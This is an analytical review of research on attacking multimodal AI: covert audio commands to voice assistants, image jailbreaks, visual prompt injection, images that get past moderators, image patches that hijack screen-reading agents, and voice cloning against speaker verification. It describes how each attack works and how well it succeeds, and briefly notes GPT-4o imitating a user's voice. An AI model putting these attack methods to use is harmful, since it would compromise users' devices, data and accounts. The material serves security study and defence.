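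The researchers wrote 200 pairs of commands, one from the user and one from the attacker, covering areas such as smart homes, banking and navigation. They disguised the attacker's command in ten ways, mixed it with the user's speech in software and sent the result once to each of 11 models. The models could call more than 50 simulated tools. The researchers used a language model as a judge to help record whether each model followed the attacker's command.

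| Disguise | Average of 11 models | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic carrier, as in DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 82.0% | 92.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Another language | 72.4% | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 70.0% | 86.5% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 53.0% | 70.5% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 45.0% | 74.0% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 37.0% | 78.5% |
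| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% | 40.0% | 66.0% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 4.5% | 16.0% |
| *Average* | *49.4%* | *49.6%* | *69.1%* |

These results extend the evidence to closed models, which have no published version for an attacker to study. Liu and colleagues discuss AudioHijack but did not run it, so their results don't replicate it. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so others can run it. The attack on Gemini and GPT-4o is also much cruder than AudioHijack. It uses a command in another language, which needs no signal processing beyond a change of volume. Most of the models obeyed the command even though it came from a different voice.

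The ultrasonic result needs more caution because an ultrasonic command only turns back into speech inside a microphone. In a test that mixes the sounds in software, the success rate depends on how the researchers imitate the microphone. The ten disguises also don't include a plain command in the user's own language for comparison, so we can't tell whether a disguise that worked 50 per cent of the time made the command less effective or whether the models would have followed only half the commands without it.

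A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model and also the most capable under attack. It carried out 93 per cent of users' requests without interference and 41 per cent when attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the attacker only 27 per cent of the time, but it carried out just 42 per cent of users' requests even without an attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that some models look safe because they are bad at following any instruction in noisy audio.

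Gemini 3 Pro sometimes obeyed both the attacker and the user. With the high-frequency disguise, it followed the attacker in 86.5 per cent of tries and the user in 51 per cent. Those figures add up to 137.5 per cent, so it must have obeyed both in at least 37.5 per cent of tries. In those cases, the user has less reason to check what else the assistant did than if it had ignored their request.

### Through the air to a commercial phone

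Liu and colleagues also played their attacks through a loudspeaker half a metre from the device. The average success rate was 69 per cent when the loudspeaker pointed straight at the device and 28 per cent when it was at a right angle. Commands in another language worked from farther away, succeeding in 10 of 12 combinations of three models and four distances (2, 3, 4 and 5 metres), although the researchers present these as individual cases, not success rates.

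The listening test used ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, on a phone. The 20 volunteers came from the researchers' laboratory, were aged 20 to 40, and had normal hearing. Each asked Doubao to check the weather and plan a route, without knowing when or how an attack would come. They went through ten attacks of each type: inaudible, distorted, and audible but hard to understand.

The inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the attacker's command about 60 per cent of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. The distorted commands were effective too, but volunteers often noticed their abrupt noises. When commands were disguised with dialect or similar means, volunteers tended to notice a voice but not understand it. That last result depends on the audience, because speaking another language does not disguise a command from someone who understands that language. Twenty people from one laboratory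 are also too few to show how the public would react.

In one demonstration, while the user was asking about the weather and a route, the phone shared its live location through a navigation app and texted the attacker the link. This is closer to the hijacked devices in the press reports than anything in the AudioHijack study, since it involved a product on sale, real sound and a completed action. However, the attacker had to be in the room, and the ultrasonic attacks also required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker. The demonstration is also a single case, and the paper describes the setting as a noisy office in one place and a quiet office in another. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the Doubao and Qwen teams, but they don't say that either company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

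### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues' own defence looks for a second speaker. It splits the sound into two tracks, compares the voices and transcribes the weaker track. If that track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful words, the system blocks the request. This cut the average success rate across the ten disguises from 49 to 14 per cent. The high-frequency attack's success rate fell from 71 to 2 per cent, but the ultrasonic attack still worked 34 per cent of the time and commands in another language 29 per cent. Warnings in the prompt were less effective than this defence when the two were compared on one of the Qwen models.

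The defence can't distinguish an attacker from a colleague talking nearby. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5 per cent of harmless requests made against the noise of a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14 per cent with cafeteria noise and 35 per cent with noise from an office meeting. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm blocked requests, which would be tiresome in an office meeting, where about one harmless request in three would need confirming. They also expect the defence to be less reliable against an attacker who replays or clones the user's voice. It would probably miss AudioHijack too, because that attack changes the echoes of a single recording and doesn't add a second voice.

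## Do image attacks work on commercial models and on agents that read screens?

Altered images can make some commercial models describe things that aren't in the picture or give an answer the attacker chose. It is much harder to make an image that jailbreaks a model the attacker has no access to. Altered images can also take over an agent that reads the screen, but in the most detailed test this worked only on the models the researchers had computed the image for.

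### Why jailbreak images rarely transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to make images that would get many models to answer forbidden requests. They used more than 40 open models, mainly from Prismatic, a research family that combines different image encoders and language models. They adjusted each image's pixels to make a set of harmful answers more probable, without limiting the size of the change. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the models' answers were.

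Every image that Schaeffer and colleagues optimized against a single model jailbroke that model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. The researchers then optimized images against eight models at once. These images jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as a single model needed, but failed on every model outside the group.

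The attacks transferred only between closely related models. Four of the models started from the same encoder, language model and adapter and differed only in how much extra data their developers had trained them on. An image computed on one of them raised the others' scores from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the original model. An image computed on eight close relatives of a target nearly reached the maximum score on that target. Even this method failed on one relative, whose adapter had gone through a separate round of training before the language model was trained.

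Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text attack of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10^104 possible versions, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10^1,900,000. With so many possibilities, an attacker can optimize an image that exploits a different quirk in each of the eight models rather than a weakness they share with a ninth.

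A follow-up by some of the same researchers offers another explanation. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish between changing a model's input and changing its internal representation of that input. In their simplest case, a model computes

output = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the input x, and w is a list of weights that turns those numbers into an output.

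Suppose model A represents an input as (3, 2) and has the weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. Model B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (2, 3), and has the weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. An attacker who changes the input so that A's representation becomes (4, 2) also changes B's to (2, 4), and both outputs rise to 4. But if the attacker adds (1, 0) directly to each model's representation, A's output rises to 4 while B's stays at 3.

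Representations in real models contain far more numbers and differ in more complicated ways. If the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the average size of a change's effect is only about √(2 ÷ πH) of the original, where H is how many numbers the representation contains. For 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2 per cent, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

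Gupta and colleagues argue that, to a language model with an encoder and adapter attached, a picture is more like a change to the internal representation than an ordinary input, because each adapter converts pictures into numbers in its own way. This would make image jailbreaks less likely to transfer between models. They compared different models' adapter outputs for the same 100 images and found no two alike.

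Their other experiments fit this explanation. Text jailbreaks computed on two Prismatic models transferred to others in the family, although success rates on the 14 new models ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Attacks that skipped the encoder and adapter and directly altered the numbers the language model receives also transferred. An attacker who can only send images can't do this, but the result suggests that the adapter is the main obstacle to transfer.

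The explanation also accounts for transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues further trained a small Llama model on three different datasets and saved 13 versions during training. These versions represented the same text almost identically, with cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the representation usually carried over from one version to another. Similar representations may also be why many AudioHijack recordings worked on the commercial versions of open models.

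### Making a closed model describe the wrong picture

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, had much more success on closed models, but with a different goal. They wanted a model to describe one picture as if it were another. Their attack, M-Attack, takes a source picture x and a target picture y and looks for a perturbation δ that makes the two similar to several image encoders:

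maximise over δ: average over encoders of cos( Enc(crop of x + δ), Enc(crop of y) )

The calculation uses three open CLIP-type encoders and no language model. At each of 300 steps, it takes a random crop of at least half the area of each picture, enlarges both crops to full size and adjusts the perturbation to bring their embeddings closer together.

The cropping mattered more than how close the two embeddings ended up. Matching whole pictures instead produced the highest similarity on the open encoders but the lowest success rate on the closed models. A perturbation that has to work in many crops can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels, so it comes to contain recognisable details of the target. Using one encoder instead of three also cut the success rate by about 40 per cent.

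The team tested 100 pictures, changing each colour value by at most 16/255. For the main measure, the commercial model described both the altered picture and the target, and another language model rated how similar the descriptions were. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. As a stricter check, they listed keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the description of the altered picture.

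| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The headline figure of more than 90 per cent therefore means that the model usually described something related to the target, but it described everything in the target much less often. The attack also needs a fairly large perturbation. With a limit of 8/255, the success rate was 82 per cent on GPT-4o, 46 per cent on Gemini and 5 per cent on Claude 3.5. With a limit of 4/255, the rates were 26, 11 and 1 per cent.

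OpenAI's o1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, but this did not protect it. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models reason only about text and use the same image processing as the ordinary versions. If the encoder misrepresents the image, the reasoning starts from a false premise.

These results are compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues. A jailbreak image has to push a language model into behaviour it was trained to avoid, and the calculation that produces the image can exploit any quirk of the adapter. M-Attack only has to make the image encoder produce an output that represents a child eating cake. Every working vision-language model has learned to put such information into words, so the attacker can rely on the target's own adapter to translate it. M-Attack is therefore closer to the older attacks on image classifiers, which researchers have long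 known to transfer.

Neither group tested the other's goal. Schaeffer and colleagues found that serious efforts to find a transferable attack mostly failed, but they explicitly don't claim that such attacks are impossible. An attacker might also adapt Shayegani and colleagues' attack on open models by using M-Attack's method to disguise a picture of something forbidden, then typing a harmless-looking question about it. Neither group tried this, so their results don't show whether this jailbreak would work on a closed model.

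### Making a closed model write a chosen sentence

*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, a March 2026 study by Ding, Xia and colleagues, extends feature matching to written messages, which can express orders such as "search for this website" that a picture of a child eating cake can't. The attack, CoTTA, first prints the attacker's sentence faintly across the middle of the picture. It then computes a perturbation that moves the picture's embedding towards both the sentence and an image of it in white letters on black. The lettering and the perturbation together stay within a limit of 16/255.

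The researchers tried this on two tasks, with 100 pictures each. In the captioning task, the model had to describe the picture, and the attacker wanted it to write a recommendation such as "Search ICML website" (ICML is a machine learning conference). In the other task, the model had to answer a science question about the picture, and the attacker wanted it to answer "None of the above". The researchers had no access to the models' parameters. For comparison, they adapted M-Attack to use the image of the sentence as its target.

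| Model | Recommendation, CoTTA | Recommendation, M-Attack | False answer, CoTTA | False answer, M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 32% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 29% | 58% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 65% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

In a larger captioning test with 1,000 pictures, CoTTA's success rate was 65 per cent on GPT-4o, 54 per cent on GPT-5 and 73 per cent on Gemini 2.5.

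Ding and colleagues say these figures test whether the model writes the exact sentence, but they again count any similarity score above 0.3 as a success. For the recommendations on GPT-4o, the average score over all 100 pictures was 0.339. Even if every failure scored zero, the 74 successes would have averaged only about 0.46. Many of those replies may have mentioned the hidden sentence as something visible in the picture without recommending anything to the user.

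The false answers are better evidence of control. On GPT-4o, the average score was 0.820 and the success rate was 82 per cent, so nearly every success must have been a near-perfect match. Damage to the picture from the perturbation alone seems unlikely to explain why a model chose "None of the above", because AttackVLM, an older attack in the comparison, produced that answer at most 3 per cent of the time.

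The researchers also removed parts of the attack to measure each one's contribution on GPT-4o. They used a slightly easier standard, comparing the model's reply with its description of the image of the sentence. The full attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 66 per cent without the faint lettering, 75 per cent without the sentence's text embedding, and 27 per cent without the image of the sentence. The large drop without the image fits the modality gap and Shayegani and colleagues' results on open models.

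Ding and colleagues assume that people won't notice changes within the 16/255 limit, but that limit is a poor guide to what people notice, particularly when part of the change forms letters across the middle of the picture. None of the models had tools, so the attack changed only what they wrote and didn't trigger any actual searches.

Claude was the most resistant model in both studies of closed models, though neither explains why. Its developer may have trained it to withstand altered images, or its image encoder may be less similar to the three open encoders that both attacks used. If the encoder is the reason, an attacker who found a more similar one might do much better.

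### Words that people can read and moderators miss

To get a message past a content filter, an attacker does the opposite and tries to make an image that people can read but the model checking it cannot. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this adversarial smuggling in *Making MLLMs Blind*. Their benchmark, SmuggleBench, appeared in April 2026 and contains 1,700 images that use nine techniques. They collected 1,100 of the images from the web and generated the other 600. At least two of three people had to agree on what each image said.

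Six of the techniques make the words hard for a model to read, for example by writing them in tiny or distorted letters, or by having an image generator form them from the trees and shadows of a landscape. The other three leave the words readable but hide their meaning. They might bury a threat in a page of irrelevant text, put it on something that looks like a receipt, or split it across several parts of a picture.

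The researchers asked each model to write down the text in the image and then judge whether the image was safe:

| Technique | GPT-5 judged it safe | GPT-5 read the text | Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it safe | Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words formed by a scene | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Low contrast | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Handwriting | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
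| Disguised as an everyday object | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| Visual puzzle | 99.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| *Average of all nine* | *98.6%* | *21.6%* | *84.5%* | *36.5%* |

Four open Qwen3-VL models judged between 88 and 92 per cent of the images safe, and the largest did little better than the smallest.

All of the models almost always failed to read words formed by a scene. Li, Ma and colleagues think that image encoders focus on local texture, such as leaves, and miss the larger pattern the leaves form. The models' true accuracy may be even lower than reported, because the scoring only checks that every character of the hidden text appears somewhere in the model's answer. A long answer in English could contain all the letters of a short word by chance.

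Poor reading alone can't explain GPT-5's results. It read 58 per cent of the messages disguised as everyday objects but judged 99 per cent of those images safe, so it must have both read and judged safe at least 57 per cent of them. The disguise may have hidden the meaning, as the researchers argue, or GPT-5 may have applied a narrower definition of harm than the people who chose the images. A test with the same words in plain print would distinguish between these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

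Two defences helped but had drawbacks. One was to give the model detailed instructions to examine the picture step by step. With these instructions, the largest Qwen3-VL model passed 83.2 per cent of harmful images, down from 90.4 per cent, but it also blocked 4.2 per cent of harmless images, up from 1.5 per cent. The instructions made no difference when the words were formed by a scene.

Further training on half of the benchmark worked much better. An older Qwen model let through 95 per cent of the harmful images in the other half before this training and 13.5 per cent afterwards. But the share of messages it could read rose only from 25 to 35 per cent. The researchers infer that the model had mostly learned to recognise the style of such images, so a new technique might get past it. The retrained model also blocked 8.2 per cent of harmless images, up from 1.6 per cent. On a platform where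 one image in 1,000 is harmful, that would mean about 82 false alarms for every harmful image posted.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits described images whose hidden text becomes visible only after an AI system shrinks them. Vision-language models have a limited input size, so the software around them shrinks large images first. The attack exploits this step, because the user sees the original image while the model receives the smaller one.

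Suppose the software reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height. Each block of 16 pixels then has to become a single pixel. These are the brightness values in one block, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 2 | 200 | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Row 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

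The simplest way to shrink the block is to keep only one pixel. If the software keeps the pixel in row 2, column 2, the whole block becomes a dark pixel with the value 80. A neighbouring block in which every pixel is 200 becomes a light pixel. The attacker can choose which blocks contain a dark pixel and so draw letters that appear at full contrast in the small picture.

In the original, the altered block's average brightness is 192.5, only 7.5 below its neighbour's. From a normal viewing distance, the eye blends the pixels, so the block looks almost the same as the rest of the surface.

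The attack has to match the software's resampling method. Bilinear resampling, another common method, blends the four pixels in the middle of the block, so the attacker would have to darken all four to get a value of 80. That would lower the block's average to 170 and make the text easier to notice in the original. If the software averaged all 16 pixels, the text would be as faint in the small picture as in the original, so shrinking the picture wouldn't help the attacker.

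Hidden text can also reach a model without any shrinking. In 2025, the browser maker Brave reported on faint text in screenshots read by AI browsers, which use a language model to answer questions about a web page or act on it. A model that receives a screenshot gets everything in the picture, including words in nearly the same colour as their background. A filter that checks only the text in the page's code would miss words that are part of an image.

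Fainter text is harder for users to notice but less likely to work, as Nagaraja and colleagues found with GPT-4-turbo. SmuggleBench shows that later models still read low-contrast text badly. Shrinking the image avoids this trade-off, because the model can then clearly read words that look faint to the user.

Plain lettering also stays readable when it is printed and photographed from an angle, so a printed sign could carry an injected instruction to a robot or vehicle that takes directions from a vision-language model. The attacker wouldn't have to hide the words, because passers-by would probably take them for an ordinary notice.

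### Image patches that take over an agent

Some agents operate a computer by repeatedly taking a screenshot, choosing an action, and clicking or typing. Anyone who can get a picture onto the user's screen can therefore supply part of the agent's input, for instance with a social media post, an advertisement or a desktop background.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested image attacks on a screen-reading agent, using what they call malicious image patches. The agent used Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models and ran in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment from Microsoft. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen and appeared either in the middle of a desktop background or as the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky.

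As in Bailey and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses a calculation to adjust the pixels until the model writes the chosen text. Here the text was a complete short program, which the agent's software would then run. One program filled up the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website, which could get an employee fired.

An agent is harder to attack than a chatbot because other software handles the screenshot first. A screen parser draws numbered boxes around buttons and text and lists them for the model. The screenshot is then resized. Attackers can't calculate gradients through the parser, so Aichberger and colleagues put their patch in an area with no boxes and checked that it didn't cause any new ones. They replaced the resizing step with an approximation that they could calculate gradients through.

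Patches computed for one task and one screen always worked in that situation and sometimes worked when the user set a different task. They never worked on a different screen. The researchers then computed patches on 12 tasks and 12 screens together, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, and tested them on others. In this table, the first figure is for an agent that always chooses the most probable token, and the second is for one that chooses more randomly:

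| Situation | Fills the memory | Opens the website |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, new tasks and screens | 100% / 89% | 100% / 90% |
| Social media, new tasks and screens | 100% / 75% | 100% / 84% |
| Desktop, different screen parser | 59% / 36% | 40% / 24% |
| Social media, different screen parser | 62% / 29% | 98% / 71% |
| Social media, after the agent has found the site itself | 67% / 45% | 42% / 38% |

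An attempt counted as a success only if the model wrote the whole program exactly. The last row is the closest to ordinary use. The agent started from an empty desktop, was asked to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky, and took up to ten steps to reach them. By then, its input also contained a record of its earlier steps, which the calculation hadn't included. The researchers added the patch to the screenshots at that point, so the test assumes that the post appears at the top of the feed.

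Aichberger and colleagues also computed one patch using three Llama 3.2 models at once. It filled the memory in at least 92 per cent of tries on each of them, but failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training, even though the instruction-trained version of that model was one of the three. This agrees with the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, and it means the patches currently threaten agents built on open models much more than those built on closed ones.

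The researchers argue that even a tiny success rate would matter if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, because one success per million users would still compromise hundreds of computers. They add that a patch could instruct the agent to share the post that contains it, and so spread itself, but they didn't test this. Their argument also depends on how many people use an agent with one of the targeted models, because showing the patch to users of other models would not help the attacker.

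Simpler attacks on agents don't have this limitation. Aichberger and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents built on the leading models of the time followed injected instructions written by people, and a study in which agents clicked on deceptive pop-ups. Both attacks use words that the user could also read, so they depend on the user not watching the screen.

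## How well does a cloned voice pass for the real speaker?

A cloned voice fakes the speaker's identity but hides nothing in the recording, so a listener hears the same words as the machine. In tests with speakers they didn't know, listeners judged good clones to be human almost as often as real recordings. Software that identifies people by voice can also accept a clone, because the clone reproduces the vocal qualities that the software compares.

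### Copying a voice from a few seconds of speech

*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses three networks to clone a voice. A speaker encoder condenses a few seconds of someone's speech into an embedding of 256 numbers that describes the voice. A synthesiser uses this embedding to produce a spectrogram of a written text spoken in that voice. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

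The Google researchers trained the encoder on 36 million short recordings from 18,000 people, labelled by speaker but without transcripts. Training pulled the embeddings of each person's recordings together and pushed those of different people apart, so they came to reflect the voice and not the words. Copying a new voice then takes a single clip and no further training. One earlier system needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech to copy a new voice.

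Clones made from about five seconds of speech per person sounded human but only roughly like their targets. On one collection of recordings, listeners gave the clones 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.49 for real speech. When listeners rated how similar two speakers sounded, two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. A clone and its target scored 3.28, less than halfway from the lower score to the higher one.

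Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the sample to three seconds with VALL-E, a Microsoft system described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. VALL-E uses EnCodec, the sound compressor that stopped the attack on Qwen2-Audio, to turn speech into tokens. EnCodec divides each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough approximation, and each later one encodes the error that remains. A three-second sample has 225 slices, so it becomes 1,800 tokens.

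VALL-E treats cloning as a matter of continuing a sequence. It receives the phonemes of the sample and of the new sentence, followed by the sample's tokens, and predicts which tokens should come next:

P(new speech) = product over t of P(cₜ | phonemes, sample, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is the token from the first codebook for slice t. A second network fills in the other seven codebooks, and EnCodec's decoder turns the tokens into sound. The model continues the sample as if the same person had kept talking in the same room, so the clone tends to keep the sample's emotion and echo. This could help an impersonator whose only sample is a voicemail.

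VALL-E was trained on far more speech than earlier systems, 60,000 hours from over 7,000 people. On one collection, listeners rated the naturalness of its speech 0.04 points higher than that of real recordings. *VALL-E 2* (2024) claims that its system is the first to reach human parity in copying voices it was not trained on.

OpenAI said in March 2024 that Voice Engine needed a 15-second sample to clone a voice, and withheld it from general release. VALL-E needs only three seconds, but sample length is a poor guide to the quality of the clone. By that month, attackers could instead use ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

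For an October 2026 study of a different attack, researchers at Imperial College London used F5-TTS, a cloning model from 2024, to make 18 minutes of speech in one person's voice. A lack of recordings is no longer much of an obstacle to cloning the voice of someone with a few public videos. Clones still vary in how closely they resemble the speaker and in whether a listener or a machine detects them.

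### A model that imitates its user

A voice model may also copy someone without being asked. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, describes rare cases during testing in which the model spoke in a voice like the user's. In one, it exclaimed "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's.

VALL-E's method suggests how this can happen. A model that predicts the next piece of sound from everything before it has the user's voice in its input, and may continue in that voice instead of its own. GPT-4o needed no cloning command because the conversation already contained a sample of the user's voice.

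OpenAI restricted the product to preset voices and added a classifier that checks whether the output has drifted from the chosen voice. According to the system card, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests. The cloning happened by accident in a 2024 model, not through an attack, but it suggests that a conversational model can learn to clone voices as a by-product of learning to speak, and that the developer then has to block this with filters.

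### What listeners can hear

Jia and colleagues' cloned voices did well at sounding human but badly at sounding like the speakers they were cloned from. A fraudster who poses as someone's sister needs a voice that does both, while one who poses as an unknown bank employee needs only a voice that sounds human.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recorded answers each. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices were artificial. A separate group of 300 heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real.

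In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested only whether voices sounded human. They also used ElevenLabs, cloning 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each, and played one sentence per voice to 50 listeners. In a further experiment, another 50 listeners heard the same recordings mixed with synthetic voices that weren't copies of anyone. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the real and cloned voices from Lavan's study to 172 people aged 18 to 30.

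| Test | Answer counted | Real recordings | Clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, pairs | "Same person" | 100% | 83% |
| Barrington and colleagues, single clips | "Real" | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | "Human" | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with generic voices added | "Human" | 72% | 70% |
| Ivory and colleagues | "Real" | 56% | 49% |

The first row gives the median listener's results, and the other rows give averages. In the first row, each real pair was two clips of one person, and each cloned pair was a real clip and a clone of the same person's voice. The median listener mistook two different people with similar voices for one person only 11 per cent of the time, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

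In the test of single clips, listeners also judged a third of the real voices to be artificial, so their suspicion is weak evidence that a voice is cloned. If one in every 100 calls used a clone and people judged calls as well as these listeners judged clips, they would flag 61 per cent of the clones and 33 per cent of the genuine calls. Only about 2 per cent of the flagged calls would be fake.

Hearing convincing clones evidently made people doubt real speech in a study by Lavan and colleagues. Listeners called the same real recordings human 81 per cent of the time when the only alternatives were generic synthetic voices, but 62 per cent when the alternatives were clones.

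Listeners gave correct answers about 64 per cent of the time in Barrington's test, compared with 51 to 54 per cent in the others. The recordings may explain the difference. Lavan and colleagues used sentences read aloud and removed breaths, clicks and background noise from every clip, as a careful forger might. Barrington's clips included spontaneous answers. Listeners were unanimously right about only six of those clips, all of them real recordings with audible mouth clicks and hesitations.

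Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to prolong the conversation. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 77 per cent for unscripted clips and 57 per cent for scripted ones. But the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and neither length nor script had a clear effect when the researchers analysed them together.

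Listeners' confidence doesn't show whether their judgements are right. Ivory's listeners rated their confidence in their judgements of voices at 3.8 out of 5, but a standard measure of whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones came out slightly below chance. Those who paid more attention to breathing were a little more accurate, which is odd because Lavan and colleagues had tried to remove the breaths. The analysis included eight possible cues, so this link may be due to chance. Brief training may not improve accuracy. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, listeners' brain responses to real and cloned speech came to differ after training, but their answers didn't improve.

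None of the three larger studies tested people on the voice of someone they knew well, and a family member might notice a wrong rhythm that a stranger would miss. But the listeners were concentrating on the voices, and when they judged whether voices were real, they knew that some were fake. A worried relative on a bad phone line has neither advantage. The clones that Ivory and colleagues used date from 2024, so even the 2026 result does not cover the newest generators.

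### How a machine compares voices

Speaker verification answers the question of whose voice it is. When a customer enrols, the system stores an embedding of their voice. On a later call, it computes a new embedding and compares the two, often with the cosine similarity used for pictures and text:

score = cos( stored embedding, new embedding )

The system accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. A false acceptance lets in the wrong person, and a false rejection turns away the right one. Suppose a bank tests its system with ten calls from a customer and ten from strangers, and gets these scores:

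- **Customer:** 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.55
- **Strangers:** 0.66, 0.58, 0.51, 0.44, 0.39, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.15, 0.08

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Customer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 10 per cent. Engineers call this the equal error rate and use it to compare systems, but a bank would probably choose a stricter threshold and ask rejected customers for other proof of identity.

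An impersonator who calls with a clone that scores 0.78 passes all three thresholds. A threshold of 0.79 would reject the clone, but it would also reject five of the customer's own ten calls, so the bank can't solve the problem by raising the threshold. A low false acceptance rate measured with strangers speaking in their own voices doesn't show how well the system rejects clones.

Voice cloning and speaker verification also share technology. Jia and colleagues trained their speaker encoder to verify speakers, so their cloner starts from the same kind of voice description that a bank's verification system checks.

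### Adversarial examples and checks for fake speech

An attacker can also fool the comparison without sounding like the victim. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts with a recording of someone else and looks for a slight perturbation that raises the score for the target speaker. In simplified form, the calculation is

minimise over δ: max( θ − S(x + δ), 0 ), while keeping δ small

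S is the system's score for the target, and θ is the threshold. This black-box attack uses the scores the system returns, and it also has to estimate θ.

This attack, FakeBob, succeeded 99 per cent of the time against both open-source and commercial systems, and it also worked over the air. Listeners found it hard to tell the speakers of the original and altered recordings apart, so a bank employee would hear someone other than the customer while the software accepted the voice as the customer's. But a telephone service that answers only yes or no gives the attacker much less information per try than one that returns scores.

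Banks and call centres can add a spoofing detector, a classifier trained to tell live human speech from synthetic or replayed speech. The caller must then pass this check as well as the identity check. Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, attacked systems that use both. They argue that detectors learn superficial differences between real and synthetic training recordings, which an attacker can remove or forge with ordinary signal processing. Because many detectors rely on the same differences, the attacker can prepare the recording without querying the target.

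Cloned-voice attacks succeeded 99 per cent of the time within six attempts on the weakest systems. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, the University of Waterloo reported a success rate of 10 per cent for a single four-second attack and over 40 per cent in less than 30 seconds. Six independent attempts with a 10 per cent chance each would succeed at least once 47 per cent of the time, so repetition alone could account for the increase. Limiting failed attempts would therefore help a great deal, as it does with a PIN.

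ASVspoof, a series of public competitions, tests how well detectors identify unfamiliar fake speech. For the fifth edition, in 2024, the organisers collected speech from about 2,000 people and fakes made with 32 attack methods. They used eight methods for training, eight for development and the remaining 16 for the final test, so the final test used only methods that were new to the detectors. The fakes included adversarial examples for the first time.

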